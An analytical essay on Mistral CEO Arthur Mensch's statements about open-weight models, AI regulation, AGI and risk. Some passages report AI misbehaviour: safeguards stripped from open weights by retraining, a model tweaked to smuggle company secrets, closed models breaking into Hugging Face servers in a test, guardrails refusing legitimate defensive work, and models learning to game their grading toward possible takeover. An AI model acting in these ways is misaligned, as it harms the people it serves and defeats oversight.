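# Arthur Mensch's interviews and talks on AI risk and openness

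## Who Arthur Mensch is and where he has spoken

Arthur Mensch (born 1992) is a French machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, AI systems that write text and code. He founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. The company became known for letting anyone download its models. Mensch has defended that practice in interviews, at conferences and before both chambers of the French parliament, usually as part of a wider argument about how dangerous AI is and what governments should regulate.

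Mensch studied at the École polytechnique and Télécom Paris, then took a doctorate in machine learning and functional magnetic resonance imaging, a technique for recording brain activity. He introduces himself in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* as "a scientist by training". After postdoctoral work on mathematical optimisation, he joined the Paris office of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in late 2020. There he co-authored the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. This kind of efficiency later became part of Mistral's pitch. In May 2024 Mensch told TIME that the company had spent a little over €25 million in twelve months, a fraction of what its competitors were spending.

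Lample and Lacroix were working at Meta when OpenAI's GPT models took off. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that the moment the three had been waiting for had come, and that they could hire a good team from the first day and move fast. He testified under oath at an Assemblée nationale hearing that they founded the company on 28 April 2023 because they saw an oligopoly forming, according to the official transcript, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). About fifteen people came with them, most of them researchers, in France and England.

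Mistral also had political experience from the start. Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 through his consulting firm. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, a period that included the last and hardest negotiations over the European Union's AI law. Mensch himself joined the French prime minister's expert committee on generative AI in September 2023, so within months of starting Mistral he was advising the government on policy that would affect the company.

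The company raised its first funding round within weeks of its founding. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* puts the round at €105 million. By May 2026 the company had about 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and in September 2026 investors valued it at €21 billion. In March 2025 Mensch told the reporter Sharon Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, that he had kept coding and doing science for the first four or five months and now spent most of his time on sales and product.

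### The terms of the debate

A *model* is the trained system, in practice a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the system performs well. An *application* is a product or service built on a model for a particular use, such as an assistant that answers a bank's customers. Thousands of applications can use the same model. The distinction matters for law because a legislator can put duties on the company that trains the model, the company that builds the application, or both.

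With a *closed model*, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and get answers through the developer's service. Goldman describes the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, Mistral's best-known American rivals, this way. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. A developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests, fix faults or withdraw the model if it is closed, but can do none of this to a copy of an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, as an open-weight model in September 2023 by posting a link from which anyone could download the files. The version it had tuned to follow instructions had no built-in moderation.

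Mensch usually says "open source", though some programmers reserve the phrase for models whose training data is also published. As Goldman points out, almost none of the open-weight companies publish theirs, and Mistral doesn't either. Licences also vary. Mistral 7B came under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Codestral, a coding model Mistral released in May 2024, was just as easy to download, but its licence ruled out commercial use.

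*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) normally means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and whether two speakers disagree can depend on which ones they use. The Fortune reporter Ryan Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, defines it as AI that can perform tasks as well as humans or better. He doesn't specify how many tasks or which humans, so on a loose reading a chess program would qualify. The same article shifts from AGI to "superintelligence", AI far beyond any human, which is a bigger claim and needs its own argument.

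In this debate, *existential risk* means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone can think this risk is negligible and still fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, mass unemployment or the slow loss of human skills.

The *EU AI Act*, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, regulates both of the levels described above. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Separate duties apply to certain uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act exempts freely licensed open models from some of the paperwork, unless they are among the most powerful, so a company like Mistral can save money if its models legally count as "open".

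### How Mistral earns its money

Mensch explained to the deputies of the Assemblée nationale how Mistral makes money when anyone can download its free models without paying. Some customers use models running on Mistral's servers and pay by the token, which is a few letters of a word or a few pixels of an image. For one model, he gave a price of €1 per million tokens sent in and €3 per million generated. Other customers run the software on their own machines. They pay for the hardware, and Mistral charges them a licence fee plus the cost of services, which can include building applications for their business. Most buyers are public bodies and large companies, including BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies. He said the consumer side was not significant.

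Mistral's free models bring in customers for its paid platform. Mensch told TIME that developers try a free model because it costs nothing, and then build something with it. Some of them later turn to the paid platform, he said, when they want to put what they built into daily use or make it faster or cheaper to maintain. The platform has also offered stronger models that Mistral kept closed.

Mistral probably cannot match the salaries at big American companies, but Mensch told Goldman that open release was a "great advantage" in hiring because scientists want to contribute to their community. Openness also suits customers who fear depending on a foreign supplier. TIME (2026) reports that in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry signed an agreement to deploy Mistral on national infrastructure. It would be much harder for a seller that keeps its weights on its own servers to serve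 such a customer.

When Mensch argues that open models are safe, he is also defending the way his company, Mistral, finds customers and staff. A law that made open release expensive or illegal would hurt Mistral directly. His arguments sometimes plainly serve Mistral's interests, as when he warned businesses in July 2026 that providers of closed AI keep their customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, remarked that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door".

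His commercial interest in openness has a limit, though. A licence like Apache 2.0 lets any cloud company host a Mistral model and sell access to it without paying Mistral. If Mistral released everything on those terms, it could earn money only from hosting and services, competing against companies with far more computing power. The most profitable strategy is probably to release enough open models to attract developers and keep enough others proprietary to charge for. A chief executive in that position would probably defend the right to release models openly but be much less keen on any duty to do so.

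The companies on the other side also have a commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and a free model of nearly the same quality lowers the price they can charge. If lawmakers come to believe that powerful models are too dangerous to release openly, companies that keep their models closed will benefit. These interests don't show whether Mensch is right that the risks of open models are small. Neither side's sincerity can settle much, so the arguments need evidence from people who don't sell the models.

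### The appearances and what each one leaves behind

Mensch has spoken in very different settings, and the surviving records vary in quality. The best is the transcript of the Assemblée nationale hearing of 12 May 2026, where he testified under oath. It runs to about twenty pages and includes the deputies' questions in full. It also keeps slips that a magazine editor would have corrected. At one point Mensch says that a very large data centre could sell about 20 billion tokens a year and so earn about 20 billion in revenue. He plainly meant tokens *worth* 20 billion, since at the prices he had quoted a few minutes earlier, 20 billion tokens would bring in €60,000 at most.

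His hearing before the French Senate's economic affairs committee two years earlier lasted about 90 minutes. French Tech Journal published edited excerpts in English translation, so fine points of wording deserve little weight. The journal dates the hearing to Saturday 25 May 2024, but the Senate's notice gives Wednesday 22 May.

TIME published the interview as questions and answers "condensed and edited for clarity", so readers can see what Mensch was replying to but not what the editor cut. He gave the interview in May 2024, the same month as the Senate hearing, so the two show his thinking at the same stage, for very different audiences.

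A podcast keeps more of the speaker's own phrasing, but the choice of host matters. In *Safety in Numbers*, Midha and Mensch (2023) discuss open models on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where Anjney Midha was a general partner. The episode was released on 11 December 2023, one day after Mistral announced a €385 million funding round in which a16z took part, so the host had a financial interest in Mistral. TIME disclosed a similar tie in 2026 through its owner, Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, another investor in Mistral.

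News reports are the least complete kind of record because reporters choose which sentences to quote and favor striking ones. Mensch's best-known remarks on AGI come from a New York Times interview of April 2024, but many readers met them in Hogg's article for Fortune, which selected from the quotations the Times had already chosen. Constantin (2026), in *A cover for the negligence*, similarly reported selections from his CNBC interview of 29 September 2026 for the technology site The Next Web. His remarks at VivaTech, a yearly technology fair in Paris, also circulated mainly as press quotations. *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), from the French public broadcaster franceinfo, took its headline from a few of his words about American rivals. Although such quotations are good evidence that he made the remarks, they give little indication of how he qualified them.

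| Date | Outlet or venue | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | a16z podcast (Midha and Mensch) | Podcast hosted by an investor in Mistral | Open and closed models; training models efficiently |
| April 2024 | New York Times | Newspaper interview; quotations chosen by reporters, some repeated by Hogg | AGI, European regulation, American dominance |
| May 2024 | TIME | Edited interview | Mistral's business, open models, regulation |
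| 22 May 2024 | French Senate, economic affairs committee | Parliamentary hearing; edited excerpts in French Tech Journal | France's competitiveness in AI |
| March 2025 | Nvidia's GTC conference | Interview with Fortune; quotations chosen by Goldman | Open models, funding, Europe |
| June 2025 | VivaTech, Paris | Conference remarks; quotations in the press | Loss of human skills through reliance on AI |
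| 12 May 2026 | Assemblée nationale, committee of inquiry | Sworn hearing; official transcript | Europe's digital dependence, defence, jobs |
| June 2026 | French media | Remarks reported by franceinfo | American rivals' calls for regulation |
| July 2026 | Appeal to business customers | Remarks reported by Stan | The hold of closed providers over their customers |
| 29 September 2026 | CNBC | Interview; quotations chosen by Constantin | The American safety debate; containing AI agents, systems that act through software tools |

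## The 2023 podcast and the 2024 TIME interview on open models and regulation

On the a16z podcast of 11 December 2023, Mensch made his plainest case against regulating models. a16z had just led a funding round that valued Mistral at €2 billion, according to *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised it. a16z's own announcement, *Investing in Mistral*, referred readers to the podcast to learn about Mistral's plans. Its author note lists the podcast's host, Anjney Midha, as a member of Mistral's board. The episode was therefore partly marketing and unlikely to include hard questions. Mensch's argument still needs an answer, because others were making it too.

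### A model as a neutral tool

The firm reissued the conversation the following May in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024) and presented Mensch's view on regulation as its main point. Mensch argued that technology is neutral, since people can use it for good or bad purposes, and that "there's no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself." He said a large language model is "not really different from a programming language", and that the people who build applications use it as one. In his view, those who want rules for models are confusing the model with the application. He argued that the law should govern what people build and do with a model, because that is where harm comes from.

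There is a practical case for this. Suppose a bank builds a loan-screening tool on a Mistral model. The bank knows whose applications the tool will screen and can test it on similar people. Mistral lacks that knowledge, and a rule addressed to Mistral would have to anticipate every possible use. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published a month before the podcast, similarly argued that rules on applications deal with real harms and can make those most responsible directly liable. The essay also favoured disclosure rules, so that people who use models have the information they need. On a strict reading of Mensch's argument, even disclosure rules would be pointless if they applied to the model's maker.

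Mensch also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The signatories said they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. The view Mensch expressed to TIME was at the far end of that range.

### "Only benefits"

TIME spoke to Mensch in May 2024 and published the interview that August. On the podcast he had argued that regulating models was pointless. In the interview he said that releasing them openly carried no risk: "I only see benefits." He argued that open source is the only way people have found to govern software collectively, and that it had worked for operating systems and cybersecurity, so the safest technologies today are the open ones. He thought the same applied to AI because it is only "a more abstract way of defining software". Nobody banned the programming language C because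 criminals could write malware in it, he said, and Mistral's models are no different. He did want controls on the quality of the applications that companies put on the market.

The interviewer then asked whether Mistral might ever find capabilities in a model that would make it withhold the weights, or not offer the model at all. "Not in the foreseeable future," Mensch answered, because, he said, Mistral's models have predictable capabilities. That doesn't really answer the question, because a developer can predict quite accurately that its next model will be good at breaking into computers, and the prediction doesn't make the model any safer to release.

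Mistral was not releasing its best models openly at the time, and sold access to them through its own service. When TIME asked why the company had changed its approach, Mensch denied that it had. He said the plan had always been to have leading open models along with some premium features for paying customers only, since "we do need to have a valid business model". He gave no safety reason, so Mistral's closed models of 2024 are not good evidence that it thought open release was dangerous.

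### Where the comparison with a programming language fails

C does very little for somebody who cannot program. An attacker who wants to write malware in C has to understand the target, find a weakness and write code that exploits it. Attackers are limited mainly by skill, so a ban on C would hurt millions of honest programmers while barely slowing attackers. A capable model supplies some of that skill. Mensch described this difference himself in the TIME interview, saying that people can now create systems by talking to them in English or French. Two years later he told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral's engineers no longer write code and instead describe what they want to agents. He also said that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos model. If so, downloading the weights is more like hiring an expert than installing a compiler. The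 comparison with C fit better in mid-2024, when TIME could describe Mistral's models as able to write code and do "basic reasoning".

The claim that models are neutral has also become less convincing, partly because Mistral itself has stopped relying on it. At the same hearing, Mensch warned that models shape language, culture and ethics. He said the models Mistral creates have "a certain politics" and write a certain type of code, so a Europe without its own models would depend on choices made in the United States and China. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, went further in an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). He questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models, and said that somebody could tweak a model's behaviour so that it smuggles secrets out of a company's systems. These may be good reasons to buy European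 models, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is "just a mathematical tool".

A model does serve good and bad ends alike, and Mensch could reply that this is all he meant by "neutral". But the same is true of dynamite, which governments license, so neutrality in this sense doesn't rule out regulation.

His appeal to the safety record of open-source software has a different weakness. Open software gets safer because outsiders find flaws, maintainers fix them, and users install the fixes to protect themselves. But if a model is good at helping attackers, they have no reason to replace it with a fixed version, so they keep the old copy.

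*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes the risks of releasing a model's weights. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and competes with Mistral for the same developers, so nobody can attribute its account to a closed rival's self-interest. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall them, and malicious users can remove the safety features with further training. One person who does so can share the altered copy with everyone else. Even users with no bad intent can weaken the safeguards by training a model on ordinary, harmless data.

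### How much risk open release adds

Open release has to be compared with a world of closed models, which people also misuse, so none of this shows that it is a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts at bypassing a model's safeguards succeed around half the time. An attacker who can often bypass a closed model's safeguards gains less from an open one.

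Closed models can also fail the people they should help. Nolan reports that during a test in July 2026, closed OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's team first tried two of Anthropic's models for its response, but their guardrails blocked much of what it asked for, so it turned to an open model from Z.ai. This incident is probably the best single piece of evidence for Mensch's side.

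Still, a company that runs a closed model can notice ten attempts, suspend the account and fix the weakness. Someone running an altered copy at home needs only one attempt and has no one monitoring them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the panel's full report of February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. But according to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also allows that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their own list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

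The benefits they have in mind include outside scrutiny and the dispersal of power. Researchers can check a developer's claims against an open model's actual behaviour, and some safety research needs direct access to the parameters. How much they can check also depends on what else the developer publishes, and Mistral does not publish its training data. Dispersing power matters a great deal to Mensch, who fears an AI oligopoly. A university or ministry that holds a model's weights can use them without anyone's permission, but it cannot make the next model. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4, its latest large model, on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months. Anyone who downloads it still relies on some company being willing to pay for a successor and release its weights too.

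Open access to models also extends to people who would misuse them, and how many of them can do so depends partly on hardware. Tse and colleagues think that the very largest open models would be misused mostly by well-resourced groups, which have the necessary computing power and expertise. That may be true of retraining such a model, but running one is easier. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral offers a compressed version of Large 4 that fits on four Nvidia chips.

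The two sides came close to a direct exchange in October 2026. Eight days after Mistral previewed Large 4, Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, told Bloomberg TV in Dublin that with open models "by definition, there's more risk". In *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, Constantin (2026) noted that Princen went further than his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written in July that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Constantin also pointed out that Anthropic had interests at stake, since it was close to listing on the stock market and its business was growing fastest in the region that includes Europe.

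Princen's version is too strong. Open release reduces control by definition, but whether it adds risk worth worrying about depends on what the model can do. A small model that translates menus, for example, would never need to be recalled. Amodei's conditional version fits the evidence better. It also weighs against Mensch's "only benefits", because it makes the answer depend on testing each model before release.

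The evidence on how current models behave is patchy. Constantin cites a finding by SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, while Anthropic's Claude refused so consistently that the benchmark could not be completed. When Mistral tested models on malicious cyber requests it had chosen itself, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, refused 87% and Large 4 refused 96.6%. Either Z.ai changed its model considerably between versions or the two sets of tests measure different things. Refusal rates also describe models as their developers release them, before anyone has tried to train the refusals away.

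The gap between open and closed models matters most for the future. Bengio's panel estimated in November 2025 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. This gives defenders some months when only closed companies have a new capability and can monitor who uses it. Within about a year, though, an open model will probably be able to do whatever the most dangerous closed model can do now. Mensch's view was reasonable for the models Mistral was giving away in 2023, but it gets weaker as open models improve. Tse and colleagues conclude that open developers should set lower capability thresholds for concern than closed developers, because they have no second line of defence after release.

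### The EU AI Act

Mensch's view of the EU AI Act softened once its text was final. In 2023 he wanted the EU to regulate how people use general-purpose models, not the models themselves, and his co-founder Cédric O warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. The final text did impose duties on model makers. But when TIME raised O's warning in May 2024, Mensch called the Act "very workable" and said Mistral already met its requirements because it documented and evaluated its models. He still worried about the duty to be transparent about training data, which he wanted legislators to weigh against trade secrets. He said Mistral's methods for selecting and treating data were a large part of its intellectual property and, for a small company, "the only thing we have".

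He said much the same to Bertuzzi (2025) in March 2025, in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*. He thought the Act had come too early and focused too much on technology, but said it was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about Europe's fragmented market and whether its companies had the ambition to adopt AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that Mistral also signed the Act's Code of Practice, a non-binding document whose signatories promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. By signing, Mistral accepted some duties as a maker of models, regardless of what Mensch said on the podcast.

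By the Assemblée nationale hearing in May 2026, Mensch was complaining about the number of rules. He told the deputies that the main burden was the lack of a single market. He had signed hundreds of documents and opened dozens of bank accounts to set up in about ten European countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on stock options. He also cited the EU's data protection regulation, its copyright rules and the AI Act, which largely overlap but differ slightly. Each of the 27 member states has its own body to enforce them, some more zealous than others.

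Mistral employs five people to deal with all this. Mensch called it tiresome but manageable for a company of Mistral's size, and said it would scare off someone starting out. He argued that regulation raises costs that only solid companies can bear, so it "favours the big", in technology more than elsewhere. Companies that lobby also benefit from new rules, and the American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

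Five people out of about a thousand is half a percent of the staff, which is a small burden. Mensch's point about fixed costs is still sound, because a ten-person start-up that needed even two people for compliance would be in trouble. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal to move the law's duties from models to applications. Only a few companies train large models, most of them rich, while thousands build applications, many of them tiny, so the proposal would shift more of the cost to the small companies he was now worried about. He could answer that application rules need only cover risky uses, such as screening job applicants. That seems right, but the developers of the largest models could ask for the same kind of exemption for everyone smaller than themselves.

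Mensch was also open to state intervention in the market. He told the deputies that regulating to protect European companies doesn't work, but in the same answer he asked for public spending on research and development in Europe. Mistral's public affairs director, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, spoke in favor of a European preference in public purchasing.

### Openness as control

In 2024 Mensch told TIME that Mistral would deploy its technology "in places where we stop having control", and he presented this as an advantage to customers. Over the next two years this became his main argument for openness. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said the real contest in AI was between open and closed systems, wherever they came from. PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI*, drawing on Bloomberg's report, quotes him calling open source a "safer bet" for countries that want to run AI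 on their own infrastructure. Here "safer" describes a supply that nobody else can interrupt, whereas in 2024 he used "safe" for technology that does no harm. The week before, he had told the Financial Times that Mistral meant to go public within a few years to "guarantee our independence", and that its annualized revenue had risen from $20 million to over $400 million in a year.

Mensch told the deputies in May that anyone who puts AI into essential services must be sure that nobody can cut off access, and that the question was not theoretical. Events proved him right within weeks, when a US export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, as Nolan reports. At a conference in July, RAISE Summit's *Who Controls AI?* (2026), he compared AI to energy, saying that a country can import some of it but not too much, and does better if it also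 exports some because that gives it leverage. In a warning to businesses the same month, he wrote that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. Stan found that he gave no evidence for his sharpest claim, that providers use what they learn about customers to decide which ones to compete with.

Mistral put the argument into practice with Large 4. It previewed the trillion-parameter model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, so that customers could "own, customize, and control" their AI. Franzen reported that Mistral expected to use a custom licence, whose terms will determine how much control customers get. The weeks in between were for further training and for testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities. This delay suggests that Mistral saw some risk in releasing the weights, though part of the purpose was to improve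 the model.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the model's score rose from 28% to 41%, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Stock told Nolan that it was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but on one index in Mistral's own announcement it scored 51%, behind two Chinese open models at 56% and 57%. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), however, concluded that outside tests supported the company's cybersecurity claims but showed gaps in programming.

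In cybersecurity, the case for control conflicts with the case for caution. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 to look for security flaws in their own applications. Stock argues that defenders need an open model for such work because closed ones may refuse it, as Hugging Face found in July. But a model that can find and reproduce a flaw in its owner's software can do the same in somebody else's, and a determined user can remove the refusals that Mistral trained into it. Once the weights are public, Stock said, "it's impossible to cut off access". Both a hospital and a ransomware gang can therefore count on keeping the model, even if Washington issues another export order.

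## The New York Times interview and the French Senate hearing of 2024

The risk of releasing a model that can't be withdrawn depends on how capable models become. In April 2024, Mensch gave his best-known answer to that question in The New York Times' *Europe’s A.I. ‘Champion’ Sets Sights on Tech Giants in U.S*. *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, a reprint in the Indian newspaper DT Next, reports that he feels uncomfortable with Silicon Valley's "very religious" fascination with AGI, which the article describes as the point when computers overtake human cognitive ability. Hogg quotes the lines that became famous, in which Mensch said that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that, as "a strong atheist", he did not believe in AGI.

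He was much more worried about American companies. He said it "wasn't safe to trust" them to set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe could not accept "a strategic dependency". He dismissed warnings that open models could help spread disinformation or build weapons. He said they came from "a fear-mongering lobby" that included Google, Microsoft and Amazon and wanted rules that would squash its rivals. Yet Microsoft had taken a small stake in Mistral that February, and Mensch told Gil that offering a model on Microsoft's cloud had brought in about 1,000 customers almost immediately. This doesn't refute him, since a company can invest in a rival and still lobby against it, but Microsoft was also helping Mistral grow.

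Mensch said AI's biggest risk was its effect on jobs. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others that would require retraining, "not in 10 years but more like in two". Since he expected that much change so soon, he evidently did not think AI was mostly hype, which makes his remark about AGI harder to interpret.

### What "I don't believe in AGI" could mean

The remark could mean that AGI is impossible, that it is possible but a long way off, or that the people predicting it reason like religious believers. These are separate claims, and atheism supports none of them. A researcher could think AGI is fifty years away, for example, and still consider the people predicting it rational.

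The usual definition of AGI describes what a system can do and involves nothing supernatural. Most atheists think the human brain is a physical object, and it already does everything the definition requires, so if anything they should find it harder to explain why no machine could. The religious tone of some AGI talk doesn't support the argument either, since people have also worshipped things that exist, such as the sun.

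Whether AGI is near is a forecasting question that depends on computing power, data, better training methods and how much further each can go. A person's views about God have no bearing on any of these.

Some evidence supports the complaint about believers. Hogg's article includes Elon Musk's guess, from the same week, that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That was too early by any broad measure, and a confident date with no stated method does look like prophecy. But Hogg also lists Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory where Mensch used to work, among those who thought AGI was only a few years away. Mensch's atheism may explain why he dislikes reasoning from faith, but it isn't evidence that Hassabis reasoned that way, or that a belief held for bad reasons must be false.

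Mensch was speaking informally to a newspaper, and his words can be read more charitably. He may have been rejecting the idea of AGI as a single, almost all-powerful being that arrives on a particular day. His later remarks fit this reading. According to Global Advisors' *Quote*, he said on a podcast in January 2026 that businesses are complex systems which "a single abstraction like AGI" cannot fix, and that AGI is largely a "north star" for improving a system over time. The summary of his CNBC interview in June, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), says he called AGI a "poor point concept", which seems to mean that no single point marks its arrival.

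On this reading, Mensch is probably right that progress is uneven and that "AGI" is a poor guide for a company deciding what to buy. But systems that improve one task at a time can still end up matching people at most tasks. They would then meet the definition of AGI, even if nobody could say exactly when they first did.

### Mensch's longer explanations

Mensch sounded quite different in long technical conversations that spring. In a public talk at the software company Figma, Gil asked him when models would be better than humans at most white-collar tasks, suggesting two, five or ten years. This is close to asking when AGI will arrive, but Mensch didn't call it a religious question. He said models were already better at a few tasks, that he expected this "to unfold pretty quickly", and that things would look very different in three years, especially if developers could make agents reliable.

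He also gave technical reasons to expect progress. He told Gil that scaling, or improving models by using more computing power and data, had not reached a limit. Models could now supervise some of their own training, he said, which reduced the need for costly human labelling. On the venture capital podcast 20VC, he estimated that training methods had improved about a hundredfold in three years, while the cost of computing fell by only around 30% every two years. If so, better methods alone made training about 4.6 times more efficient each year. Many people who expect AGI soon use similar arguments.

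Mensch also told Harry Stebbings, the host of 20VC, that good data was scarcer than computing power for text models, and that general-purpose models were "a bit bloated" for specific jobs. He told Gil that predicting the next word would not by itself solve problems in the hard sciences, and that models might have to learn physics from simulators. When Gil described training as running a supercomputer for weeks to produce a file, Mensch replied that training was "basically zipping the world knowledge" and not much more.

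He was more dismissive about safety. He told Gil that existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific evidence behind it, and that there was also a lack of evidence that language models would help people make biological weapons. He wanted to focus on controlling models' output, handling their biases and setting their "editorial tone". When Stebbings asked what worried him most in the world, he said global warming, which he called "a race for survival".

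Although existential risk is not hard to define, its likelihood is difficult to estimate, and there was little direct evidence in early 2024, so Mensch had a point. His claim to Gil that generating text is "never an enabler of very harmful behavior" was weaker. He was comparing text with faked voices and videos, which he took seriously. But computer code is text, and so are the commands an agent uses to operate other software. A model that writes both well can break into a computer network using only text.

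### What has happened since

The best evidence on timing comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

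This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim that AGI is far off. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure is for work with answers that can be checked. It also assumes a 50% failure rate, which an employer would not tolerate for long. Still, anyone who took Mensch's remark in the Times as a reason to expect slow progress was badly misled, while his answer to Gil has held up much better.

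The mathematical results of 2026 bear more on whether AGI is possible. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Another AI model, Fable, helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

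Original research was among the most likely places for models to meet a permanent barrier, and they have now produced it in one of the most demanding fields, though this does not prove that machines can match people at most intellectual tasks. The results also make "zipping the world knowledge" look like a poor description of what models can do, since the counterexamples were not existing knowledge that a model could compress. Mensch anticipated some of this in his more technical comments. He told Gil that his co-founders had worked on proving theorems at Meta by putting a language model inside a loop that tries many possible steps, and that faster models and better hardware would make this kind of search more effective.

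METR's measurements and the proofs give people who predict AGI something other than faith to reason from, though they don't show how those people actually reason. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, takes the opposite view to Mensch on the danger. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is about training, which rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. As they become more capable, they may find ways to score well that their developers would hate but fail to notice.

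The argument assumes that AI systems are good at getting what training rewarded and that people cannot reliably check them, but it does not require a god. Researchers can test part of it by checking whether models game their grading. Mensch could reasonably dispute the large step from such gaming to a takeover, or the three-year estimate, which is Christiano's personal judgement, but calling the idea religious doesn't answer it.

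### The Senate hearing

Mensch appeared before the French Senate's economic affairs committee on 22 May 2024. According to French Tech Journal's excerpts, he told the senators that he had founded Mistral to offer an alternative to "the natural course of things", which meant leaving control of AI to the four companies that had captured most of the value of technology over the past twenty years. He said their dominance would let them take most of the gains from the next industrial revolution too. AFP's *Europe's AI stars step out of US shadow* (2024) reported that he warned on stage at VivaTech the same week against American dominance of AI.

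Mensch also worried about AI's effect on culture. He told the senators that anyone who makes a model that generates content also selects its biases and values. In the Times interview, he had called this a more imminent threat than AGI, saying that models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways". If most people write, search and learn through a handful of models, a few companies select those biases and values for them.

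Mensch proposed openness as the remedy for both problems. Developers who have a model's weights do not have to rent it from one of the giants, and they can train it further to build in what he called "the values they choose". He made the same case to Stebbings, saying that Mistral wanted to bring "freedom to developers".

Others shared his worry about concentration. A week after the hearing, France's competition authority heard representatives of Mistral, Google and Microsoft for an inquiry into generative AI that it had opened on its own initiative (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The think tank cep argued that competition in generative AI was both an economic necessity and a precaution to protect democratic values. It saw no competition problem in training data at the time, but thought regulators should watch exclusive deals between AI companies and the media.

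Open weights only partly solve the economic problem, because anyone who uses them still needs chips and data centres. Mensch acknowledged to Stebbings that AI companies have "a strategic dependency" on Nvidia. He told the senators that the big cloud companies were both competitors and partners. Mistral had about 1,500 chips, a few percent of what its competitors had, so it had to rely on large American suppliers even though it was founded to break up an oligopoly. Partly for this reason, he was building data centres in France and Sweden by 2026.

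His answer on values works better, though it mostly gives the choice to companies and governments, because few people will ever retrain a model. A newspaper or a school system might, and its readers or pupils would then get the values it had picked. It is still better for thousands of organisations to make these choices than for four. But retraining cannot change everything, because some of a model's character comes from its original training. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of Mensch's March 2024 appearance on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, a model's ability in a language such as French comes largely from that first stage.

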